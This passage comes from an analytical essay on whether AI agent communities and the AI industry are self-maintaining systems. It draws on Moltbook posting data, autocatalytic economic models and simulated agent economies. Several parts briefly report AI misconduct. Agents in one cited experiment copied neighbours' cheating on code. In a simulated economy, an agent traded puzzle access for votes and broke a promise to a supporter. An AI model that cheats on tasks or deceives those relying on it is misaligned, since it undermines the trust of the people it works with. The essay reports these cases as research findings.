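The shutdown is less convincing evidence than it first appears. Li also reports that regular posters rose from 9.2 per cent of active agents before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent in the days after it, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people did. That contradicts the other explanation, and scheduled agents needed new tokens too. Li gives the shutdown's length as 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart. The whole site may not have been down. Eziz (2026),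 in *Fast Response or Silence*, found that an archive contained 38,166 posts but no comments from a 42-hour period between 31 January and 2 February.

The token reset is better evidence about upkeep. If Li's account is right, no agent could restore its own access, so the exchange depended on people to reconnect its members. Many people probably didn't reconnect their agents. Of the 629 agents Li had classed as autonomous in the first part of the study, 75.4 per cent posted nothing in the second.

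The most famous themes also seem to have depended on people. Li traced six of them to their first appearance, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43 per cent of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06 per cent afterwards.

### How long the threads lasted

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, analysed 122,438 posts from about the first week and the comments on them. They mapped who responded to whom and found a sparse network in which a few agents attracted much of the attention. Agents seldom responded to those who had responded to them, and pairs rarely kept up an exchange.

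Eziz measured how far conversations went in the same week. Only 9.6 per cent of comments ever received a reply, compared with about 36 per cent in a sample from six technical forums on Reddit. Half of the replies arrived within five seconds. Posts that drew any comments received an average of 5.57 direct comments. Each of those comments received 0.153 replies on average, and each of those replies received 0.008.

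For a thread to sustain itself, each message must lead to at least one more on average. At the rates Eziz found, 100 comments on a post lead to about 15 replies, and those 15 together lead to roughly 0.1 further replies. The thread dies out for the same reason as the group of requesters and solvers in which each result prompted only half a new question on average.

The pattern continued after the first week. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected about 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, up to 9 March. In 85.6 per cent of conversations, no reply received a reply, and 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads. A classifier found no argumentative connection to the post in 64.6 per cent of comments, though these would include friendly greetings as well as irrelevant comments.

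Changes to Moltbook's instructions had a much larger effect on activity. Zerhoudi and colleagues link a March redesign of the heartbeat checklist to a halving of daily posts. Agents largely ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. The site was changing in other ways at the same time, so the timing alone does not prove that the redesign caused the drop, but that explanation fits the way agents receive their instructions.

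Moltbook survived its purchase by Meta on 10 March, and *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) records no visible break in posting or commenting around that date. But most individual agents did not last. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) finds that activity peaked in the second week and then declined. Tens of thousands of agents were active for less than two weeks, and only hundreds for three months or more.

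### Did communication keep itself going?

On this evidence, the communication did not sustain itself. Posting continued for months because timers activated the agents, the agents followed a company's checklist, and people connected them and paid for their computing. Messages sometimes led to other messages, so there was some communication in Luhmann's sense, if we accept that agents can supply the understanding. But comments led to far too few new comments to replace themselves.

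A defender could reply that threads end among people too, and that society continues because people start new ones. A count of replies would also miss any influence on an agent that might read a post without answering it and write something related the next day. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for this wider influence and found little. Agents' writing changed only modestly as they took part, interacting did not make them more alike, and no shared points of reference lasted. The lack of lasting reference points also counts against closure of constraints, because a lasting convention that posts kept renewing would have been one of the best candidates for membership in a closed set.

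Other evidence makes Moltbook look more like a human community. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. They found similar statistical patterns: a few agents are very active, a few posts are very popular, and attention fades with time. But these patterns describe how activity is distributed, and they could appear even if few messages responded to what earlier ones said.

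The result may reflect how Moltbook worked more than what agents can do. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, its agents kept no memory between sessions and had no goals of their own. Agents can influence one another strongly in other settings. In Vaid's experiments, for example, agents that saw their neighbours' code readily copied the neighbours' cheating.

An experiment could separate the effects of the messages and the timers. Researchers could leave the heartbeat on but show agents only old posts from an unrelated forum. If the agents wrote as much as before, and about the same things, earlier messages on the site were not producing later ones. The researchers could then turn the heartbeat off and let agents wake only when another agent mentioned or answered them, which OpenClaw allows. At the reply rates Eziz measured, posting would soon stop.

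People, by contrast, kept talking about Moltbook. Screenshots of its posts spread across human social media, and operators may have prompted their agents to write more of whatever attracted attention. On Esposito's account, the agents' posts became artificial communication when people read them. We could not be sure that the agents understood one another, but their human audience understood the posts and also supplied much of the activity that kept the famous themes going.

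## Technologies and economies as autocatalytic sets

Moltbook's agents exchanged posts and comments, while people in an economy exchange goods, some of which help to make other goods. A hammer speeds up making a table without becoming part of it, much as an enzyme speeds up a reaction. Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2012) therefore suggested in *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* that a whole economy might be an autocatalytic set, though they called the idea speculative.

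In this analogy, goods are molecules, and a process that turns wood and nails into a table is a reaction. Tools, conveyor belts and computers are catalysts, and so are services that speed up production. Raw materials such as trees and iron ore make up the food set.

### Steel, machine tools and mines

Consider an invented economy with three processes:

1. Mining: underground deposits → iron ore + coal, with mining machines as the catalyst.
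2. Steelmaking: iron ore + coal → steel, with a furnace as the catalyst.
3. Machine building: steel → machine tools, mining machines and furnaces, with machine tools as the catalyst.

The food set contains only the deposits. The three processes can build every input and catalyst they need from these deposits, so they form a RAF set. The processes could not have started with their catalysts in place, because mining machines contain steel. But people dug ore by hand and smelted it in clay furnaces long before they had machine tools, which corresponds to a slow uncatalysed reaction.

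The machines also come close to closure of constraints. A machine tool depends directly on other machine tools for its shape and on the furnace for the composition of its steel. The furnace depends on machine tools for the shape of its parts. Mining machines belong to the set too, because machine tools shape them and the other machines depend on them indirectly. If the time scales differ as closure requires, this loop passes the test that the hunters and cooks failed. All three kinds of machine wear out, so the economy has to keep replacing them.

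The list leaves out the workers. We could add them to the food set or require the economy to produce them, which would add farms, houses and schools to the list.

### Economies made at random

Hordijk and Kauffman (2022), in *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, tested the idea on simulated economies. Each began with ten goods, and combinations of up to four goods could yield new ones. In each time step, a given pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of yielding a new good, and a given trio had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The number of goods grew slowly for a long time and then shot up. In one run it rose from 405 to 1,144 in six steps.

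In Hordijk and Kauffman's model, every good had the same small probability of catalysing the production of any other. They tried 16 values of this probability, with 1,000 runs for each. Below 0.003 they never found a RAF set, and above 0.006 they almost always did. At 0.0044 they found one in about half the runs, and each good catalysed the production of five or six goods on average.

When a RAF set appeared, it usually included most of the economy. Removing one process from a large set generally did little harm, but a few removals destroyed almost all of it. This model has only one way to make each good, so losing a process also stops everything that needs its product.

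Hordijk and Kauffman conclude that their results "strongly support" the view of the economy as an autocatalytic set. That is too strong, because the simulation contains no data about real economies. It shows that a random network passes the test if catalysis is common enough, but not how common catalysis is in real economies. Lifson's objection to Kauffman's chemistry also applies. In an economy with a million goods, a catalysis probability of 0.0044 would mean that the average good speeds up the production of 4,400 others. Computers may do that, but most goods do not. Hordijk and Kauffman suggest a variant in which a few goods do most of the catalysing, and they expect similar results. In a review the same year, Hordijk wrote that the economic version of the theory still needed a more formal foundation and examples from real data.

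### How a self-sustaining network collapses

Economies also shrink, and industries disappear. Jain and Krishna's *Large extinctions in an evolutionary model* studies how this can happen without a large outside shock, using a model of 100 chemical species in a pond. Its definition is looser than the RAF test, since it counts a set as autocatalytic if each member has a catalyst within the set, whatever its inputs are.

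The simulation repeats three steps:

1. The species grow at rates that depend on their catalysts until each one's share of the total settles.
2. One of the species with the smallest share disappears.
3. A new species replaces it, with random catalytic links to the others.

In one run, no autocatalytic set existed until step 2,854, when a new species and an existing one happened to catalyse each other. Other species joined this pair, and by step 3,880 the set included all 100 species. At step 5,042 the number of surviving species fell from 100 to 3. The loss of one species had weakened the core, the group of mutual catalysts that supported the rest. Two species at the edge of the network, which had catalysed each other since step 4,695, then took over as the core.

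Over 1.55 million steps, Jain and Krishna counted 701 crashes in which more than half the species died out. In 612 of these, nothing remained of the old core:

- In 136 crashes, the loss of a single species destroyed the core and left no autocatalytic set.
- In 241, a newly formed loop displaced the core. Jain and Krishna compare this to the car, which made the horse-drawn carriage and its supporting trades obsolete.
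- In 235, an older loop took over after the core had lost an important member.

*Formation and Destruction of Autocatalytic Sets in an Evolving Network Model* compares the model's sudden crashes and slow recoveries with those in financial markets and the fossil record. The resemblance is loose, because a species dies out in the model when its share of the total falls to zero, whereas a real industry can keep its size while the rest of the economy outgrows it. But the model shows that mutual support doesn't guarantee survival. At step 5,042, a loop replaced the core it had depended on.

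### Firms that live by using their skills

The sociologists John Padgett and Walter Powell applied similar ideas to firms in their book *The Emergence of Organizations and Markets*. *Economic Production as Chemistry II* (Padgett, McMahan and Zhong, 2009), a chapter written for the book, treats a firm as a container for skills. Each skill turns one type of product into another, such as type 1 into type 2.

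The simulation scatters 200 skills at random among 100 firms. A firm that has transformed a product passes it to a random neighbour. If the neighbour has a skill that can transform the product further, the simulation copies one of the two skills to represent learning by doing, and deletes a random skill somewhere in the economy to represent forgetting. A firm that loses all its skills goes bankrupt.

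A firm survives in the long run only if it takes part in at least one chain of skills that loops back to its start, such as 1 → 2, 2 → 3 and 3 → 1. In this model, skills are always disappearing and trade between firms renews them, which is closer to self-maintenance than Hordijk and Kauffman's simulation, where goods never wear out.

Nobody in this model economy plans anything or even wants to cooperate. Padgett and colleagues argue that much economic organization doesn't depend on people being complicated. Their model supports the more modest claim that loops of production can last without anyone intending them. It can't show how much intentions matter in real markets, because it doesn't include intentions.

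### Fifty million patent applications

Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2017), in *Technology networks*, looked for autocatalytic sets in patent data. They matched more than 50 million patent applications to about 500,000 firms in over 3,000 regions of 39 countries, then studied 121 fields of technology from 1980 to 2011.

In their network, one field catalyses another if regions that specialise in the first tend to specialise in the second a year later. The strength of the link from field i to field j is

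B = (1/uᵢ) Σᵣ Mᵣᵢ(t) Mᵣⱼ(t+1) / dᵣ(t+1)

Here M is 1 if region r specialises in the field that year and 0 otherwise, uᵢ is the number of regions that specialise in i, and dᵣ is the number of fields in which r specialises. B is the probability of arriving at j if we pick a random region that specialises in i, then a random field in which that region specialises the next year. The researchers kept only links stronger than expected by chance, based on 1,000 randomised networks for each pair of years.

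A study of patents that used Jain and Krishna's definition found a single autocatalytic set that grew over time. In the early 1980s the set accounted for about 10 per cent of patents and consisted almost entirely of chemistry and metallurgy. By the last decade of the data it included just over half the fields and almost 80 per cent of patents, and every field of electrical technology had joined its core. On average, fields in the set had twice as many patents as other fields at the start and ten times as many by 2011.

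Some of the links that Napolitano and colleagues interpret as flows of knowledge could arise simply because regions usually keep their specialities for longer than a year. If two fields share the same regions, perhaps because both need the same universities, each will seem to come before the other. The method would then draw links in both directions, which is enough to make an autocatalytic set. The randomized networks match how widespread each field is and how diverse each region is, but not this lasting overlap. The researchers suggest repeating the analysis with patent citations, which would be better evidence because a citation identifies a particular earlier invention.

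### Prices, owners and choices

The RAF definition doesn't include prices, so a steelworks that loses money on every tonne passes as easily as a profitable one. It also leaves out ownership, although an owner can refuse to sell the only machine that makes a vital part. Nor does it account for people choosing to stop using a tool that still works.

A defender could answer that the RAF test also ignores reaction speeds in chemistry. On this view, prices, owners and choices affect which processes run and how fast, while the test determines only whether the economy could renew its tools from its raw materials. This is fair, but the omission matters more in economics. A chemist can measure a reaction's speed and expect it to stay the same under the same conditions, but a factory owner may suddenly close a factory because of a rumour.

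Another objection is that almost any economy passes the test. A medieval smith who used hammers to make hammers would pass, given iron, charcoal and labour, and so would the modern world economy. The test is more informative for part of an economy. A country that imports all its machine tools fails unless we count the imports as food, so we learn what the country can't replace by itself.

The person applying the test also decides what counts as a catalyst. A hammer clearly counts, but roads, laws and money speed up production too. As in chemistry, a broad enough definition of a catalyst can make a network pass. The patent study avoids choosing catalysts by hand, but its links may not represent catalysis.

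### Six agents and three puzzles a day

Researchers can log every transaction in a simulated economy of AI agents. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran 24 small worlds for 25 days, each with six identical agents that used GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 points of energy and lost 3 a day, plus 0.08 for each call to its model. An agent that ran out of energy stopped operating permanently.

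Each day the agents could work on three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 points. New energy came only from solutions that a checking program accepted. Agents could also send messages, hold elections and give each other energy.

In the 12 main worlds, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 points. At the experiment's prices, their model calls and daily charges cost about 3,800 points, roughly four times what they earned. The average agent lasted 11 days, slightly less than an agent that did nothing would have lasted. The agents had enough work available to support themselves, since solving the hardest puzzle every day would have covered the usual running costs of all six.

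The agents developed economic relations. They made 86 transfers, and 34 of these went to agents that could not otherwise pay the next day's charge. Thirty of those recipients survived the charge. Some transfers were loans, and some agents offered access to puzzles in return for votes. One candidate promised a supporter a puzzle, won the election, gave the puzzles to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

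The election winner assigned the puzzles in half of these worlds, and the software assigned them at random in the rest. Giving the winner this power increased inequality, but it also reduced the number of days on which puzzles went unassigned and shortened the longest periods in which an agent got no work.

In four further worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. The agents made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds, but still competed for puzzles. In a separate world without puzzles, they talked and held elections but transferred nothing. Zhang and Shang take this as evidence that transfers need productive work. The evidence is weak because it comes from one run, in which a limit on model calls stopped all six agents while they still had energy.

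The experimenters fixed the puzzles, rewards, charges, checking program, voting procedure and means of transfer, but did not tell the agents whether to share, lend or keep promises. The experiment therefore shows that agents can form economic relations under rules that people supply, but not that the agents would create such rules themselves.

The agents' products did not sustain the economy either. No agent needed another's puzzle solution to do its own work, and solutions brought in energy only because the checking program awarded it. If we count the model, the puzzles and the checking program as food, puzzle-solving meets the RAF definition without any catalyst made by the agents. A gift of energy is not a catalyst, because the recipient uses it up.

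### Who makes the catalysts?

Agents outside the laboratory can trade with people as well as with each other. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call an agent economy permeable to the extent that it and the human economy can affect each other. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default, with agents in effect taking part in the existing economy. For example, two people's assistants might try to book the same holiday apartment, and one could pay the other to withdraw.

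Tomašev and colleagues favour partly insulating the agent economy, for example with a separate currency for agents, so that a crash there would not spread. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden fall in the stock market. But they think a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because it could not serve anyone outside it.

Permeability is different from self-maintenance. Zhang and Shang's agents could not trade with the outside world, but they relied on it for everything except their decisions and solutions. Agents elsewhere make some of their own catalysts:

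| Catalyst | What it speeds up | Who makes it now |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, notes and stored skills | Later tasks | Agents, in some systems |
| Training code and data | Making new models | People and models together |
| Model weights | All the agents' work | Developers, through training |
| Checking programs and payment systems | Approving and paying for work | Mostly people |
| Chips and data centres | Every call to a model | Human firms |

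Zhang and Shang could extend their experiment by letting agents sell each other tools that reduce the number of model calls a puzzle takes. If one agent's tool helped another agent repair a second tool, and the second tool helped repair the first, the two would form a small autocatalytic set that the agents had made themselves. Deleting either tool would show whether the economy could replace it and how much energy the agents lost as a result.

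For chips, the loop would have to run through human firms. An agent might design a better chip, a factory might make it, and the agent might then run on it. A permeable economy makes such loops possible, but any autocatalytic set that produced the chips would have to include the factory's machines as well as the agents' designs.

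## Labs, users and markets as one self-maintaining system

If the loop that makes AI's chips has to run through human firms, we could count those firms as part of the system. On this view, AI maintains itself once the boundary takes in the companies, staff, users, chip makers, power suppliers and investors. The loop has four links:

1. Users pay for access to models.
2. The companies that own the models spend this revenue, along with investors' money, on computing power.
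3. Staff and existing models use the computing power to build better models.
4. The better models attract more users.

A bakery works in much the same way, since it sells bread to buy flour and bakes more bread. It differs in the third link, because bread doesn't help with the baking.

*The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) gives one argument for a wide boundary, which is that people, AI agents, robots, computing and energy systems increasingly share in economic action. It treats energy as internal to such an economy because a firm with an unreliable power supply can't make much use of AI. This shows what the economy needs to act, but not what maintains it. Under closure of constraints, a system can take in electricity from outside, as an organism takes in food. But the power stations and transformers that supply the electricity are constraints, and someone has to repair them.

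No source used here applies closure of constraints to the AI industry as a whole, so the conclusions about the industry come from applying the definition directly.

### Does the money come round?

Anthropic's accounts give some evidence about the first two links. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so revenue covered about 97 per cent of operating costs. The company had made an operating profit in the previous quarter and blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

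Customers were therefore close to paying for Anthropic's current operations, but the company has also committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company can presumably spread the payments over many years, but investors or lenders will have to supply much of the money unless revenue keeps growing.

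Investors' money is a supply, like the allowance that kept the OpenLife agents running, so the loop's need for it does not count against closure. But the loop may shrink or stop growing if investors lose confidence.

The fourth link is harder to test. Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion a year earlier, and we would expect such rapid growth if better models attract users. But lower prices, more sales staff or a general spread of AI through business could also have caused it, and we can't separate these causes using a company's accounts.

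### Who builds the successor?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) cites figures from the lab showing that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

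These two figures are compatible, because a model can write every line of a change that an engineer requested and corrected. The code could then depend directly on both the model and the engineer. But engineers wrote such code without models until a few years ago, so it may not need the model's contribution.

Mossio and Bich point out that rivers would flow even if they never dug their own beds, and the same point applies here. If AI has not made research much faster, new models would probably still appear even if the old ones stopped writing code. In that case, the models' essential contribution to the loop is the money they earn.

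More recent evidence suggests a larger contribution from AI systems. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links this self-improvement to the lab's faster release schedule.

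This may not contradict the October report. The models may have become more useful in the meantime, or they may have kept progress at its usual rate while the research became harder. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measurement, but measurements of this kind soon go out of date. In Epoch AI's experiment, models fell far short of a training method invented by people, which suggests that people still supply many of the ideas.

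A lab could test the dependence by giving two similar teams the same computing power and withholding the models from one. The trial would have to last for months, because engineers used to reviewing a model's code may at first be slow to write their own.

### AI's part in chips and data centres

Google has published several measurements of what AI contributes to its hardware. *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2024) describes a program that arranges blocks of circuitry on Google's AI chips. The program placed 25 blocks in the sixth generation of these chips, and its layouts needed 6.2 per cent less wire on average than the layouts Google's engineers made.

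*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that runs on Gemini models. The agent found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. It also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, cutting training time by 1 per cent, and removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future chip.

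Newer models can probably do more, but all of these results are improvements to things that already worked. No AI system manufactured a chip or replaced a broken one in any of them.

The circuit is still interesting because it belongs to a loop we would miss if we looked only at agents. A Gemini model's weights shape the circuit design, which shapes the mask, a stencil used to project the pattern onto silicon. The mask shapes the chip, and the chip channels the currents that train a later Gemini model. If we count each step as a single process and treat successive models as one continuing model, every dependence in this loop is direct. The steps also take very different lengths of time, as closure requires.

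The weak point is again the model's contribution. The chip would have worked with the unnecessary bits left in, so it doesn't depend on the model for anything it needs. The mask is also a problem if we divide the processes more finely. The factory still has to etch the pattern into the silicon after the mask projects it, so the chip depends on the mask only indirectly.

If a future model designed a whole chip that no human team could match, the first objection would no longer apply. There would then be a good case that the loop is closed, although it would include a factory that people maintain.

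### A measure from a lunar factory

Engineers use "closure" in a different sense that bears on this dispute, to mean how much of what a system needs it can supply for itself. In 1980 a NASA study group designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), assesses the factory's closure separately for matter, energy and information, and counts control of the work as information.

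Earlier studies of space manufacturing had estimated that a factory could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure for matter. Engineers called the remainder, such as microelectronics and ball bearings, "vitamin parts" because a factory would need only small amounts of them but couldn't do without them. At 96 per cent closure, a 100-tonne factory would need four tonnes of parts from Earth for each copy.

Engineering closure is a matter of degree, and every imported part lowers it, whereas closure of constraints sets no minimum share.

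For AI, the engineering measure depends heavily on the boundary:

| What we include | What it makes for itself | What it still imports |
|---|---|---|
| A group of agents | Notes, tools, some code | Weights, chips, power, technicians |
| An AI company | The same, plus weights, training code and graders | Chips, power, new staff |
| The company, chip makers and power suppliers | The same, plus chips and electricity | Steel, food, schools, most machine tools |
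| The world economy | Nearly everything | Sunlight and raw materials |

The share rises with each row because each boundary includes more human industry. The world economy would have scored almost as high in 1980, when it contained no language models. A high score therefore shows that AI is part of a productive system, but not that AI does much of the production.

How much AI supplies also depends on what we count. It supplies more than half of the production code at Google DeepMind if we count lines, but about 12 per cent if we count changes that needed no person. By weight, the measure used in the NASA estimates, a group of agents supplies nothing. Microelectronics were a small part of the lunar factory, but they make up most of what a model runs on.

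### Can an organization of people have closure?

Mossio and Bich have doubts about closure beyond biology, but in a footnote they limit these to systems whose constraints include no living things. They have no objection in principle to closure in ecosystems, or even in large climate systems that include organisms. An industry includes people, so their doubts do not apply to it directly.

They hold that a system with closure has its own continued existence as its goal, whether or not it is an organism. If the AI industry had closure, its goal would be to keep itself going, even if every company in it existed to cure disease. A critic could treat this surprising consequence as a reason to reject the account. A supporter could reply that industries often outlast the purposes people founded them for, although that could also happen because the people in them want to keep their jobs.

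Nunes-Neto and colleagues suggest that closure can apply, "at least in principle", to systems that combine people and nature. In their apple-growing example, however, people regulate the closed set without belonging to it. The AI industry doesn't fit this pattern well, because its models, chips and servers do not maintain one another as the living things on the farm are supposed to, and people have to do most of that maintenance.

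Including people creates a different problem, because a list of people splits into separate closed bodies, like the hunters and cooks. Nunes-Neto and colleagues prefer to describe the social part of a system by its norms, because one person can be a teacher at work and a mother at home. We might avoid the problem in a similar way, by listing an industry's skills and procedures instead of its employees.

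Engineers gain much of the know-how needed to train a large model by running the training software and seeing what goes wrong, and they use what they learn to rewrite the software. The know-how and the software therefore depend directly on each other. They change on different time scales, since a skill takes years to build and a code change may take a day. The skill also fades without practice. The case for closure is stronger for this pair than for anything the models do for the chips, and neither the know-how nor the software is a person's body.

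The same argument applies to a shipyard, where workers learn by using the yard's moulds and frames and then build new ones. If the argument is sound, human organizations can have closure, and many had it long before AI. Montévil and Mossio might answer that skills are not separate from the bodies that have them, which would bring the split back. Their definition doesn't settle this, because it lets us describe a constraint at more than one level.

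### Do people need the loop?

AI companies need people far more than most people need AI companies. The models would stop if the people who run the power grid stopped working. An engineer's salary helps maintain the engineer's body only after the engineer buys, eats and digests food, and another employer could pay that salary. Chip makers and power companies had customers before language models existed. If every model disappeared, some firms would fail and many investors would lose money, but the economy would still produce food, steel and electricity.

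Closure requires dependence in both directions, but the dependence need not be equal. Unequal dependence does affect how we describe the system. The human part already has many loops of its own that would continue without AI, such as machine tools that make machine tools, while the AI part has at most a few loops among files, all of which would stop without people.

This could change without any advance in AI. Cities once managed without electricity, but few could now, because they have lost the equipment and skills for it. Similarly, if companies stop training programmers, the fact that engineers used to write this code themselves will be a weaker reason each year to think it can be maintained without the models. Eventually the code would depend on the models because nobody would be left who could do their work.

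Whether people control a system is a separate question from whether it maintains itself. Gondauri and Batiashvili use "human sovereignty" for an arrangement in which people set the goals, decide what to do in exceptional cases and can override the system, even if they don't perform every task. People could keep that power over a system that maintained itself, as a brewer does over yeast, or lose it over one that they still had to repair every day.

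### An AI collective, or a society with AI in it?

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. They expect people to live within a network of such agents and compare the change with earlier transitions, such as the origin of multicellular bodies.

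"Symbiotic" suggests two partners that could each be described as maintaining themselves, like the alga and fungus in a lichen. On present evidence, AI is more like mitochondria, which belong to the cell's closed set but hardly maintain themselves. AI could likewise become essential to an economy that has closure while people and their machines still did most of the upkeep.

The name we give the whole matters if someone uses its closure as evidence about its AI parts, though a supporter of the wide boundary could say that the name makes no difference as long as the whole maintains itself. To call the closed system an AI collective, we should be able to remove every job done by people and still find a loop among the remaining constraints, including those that keep the hardware working. At present that loop would break the first time a disk failed, because a technician would have to fix the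 problem.
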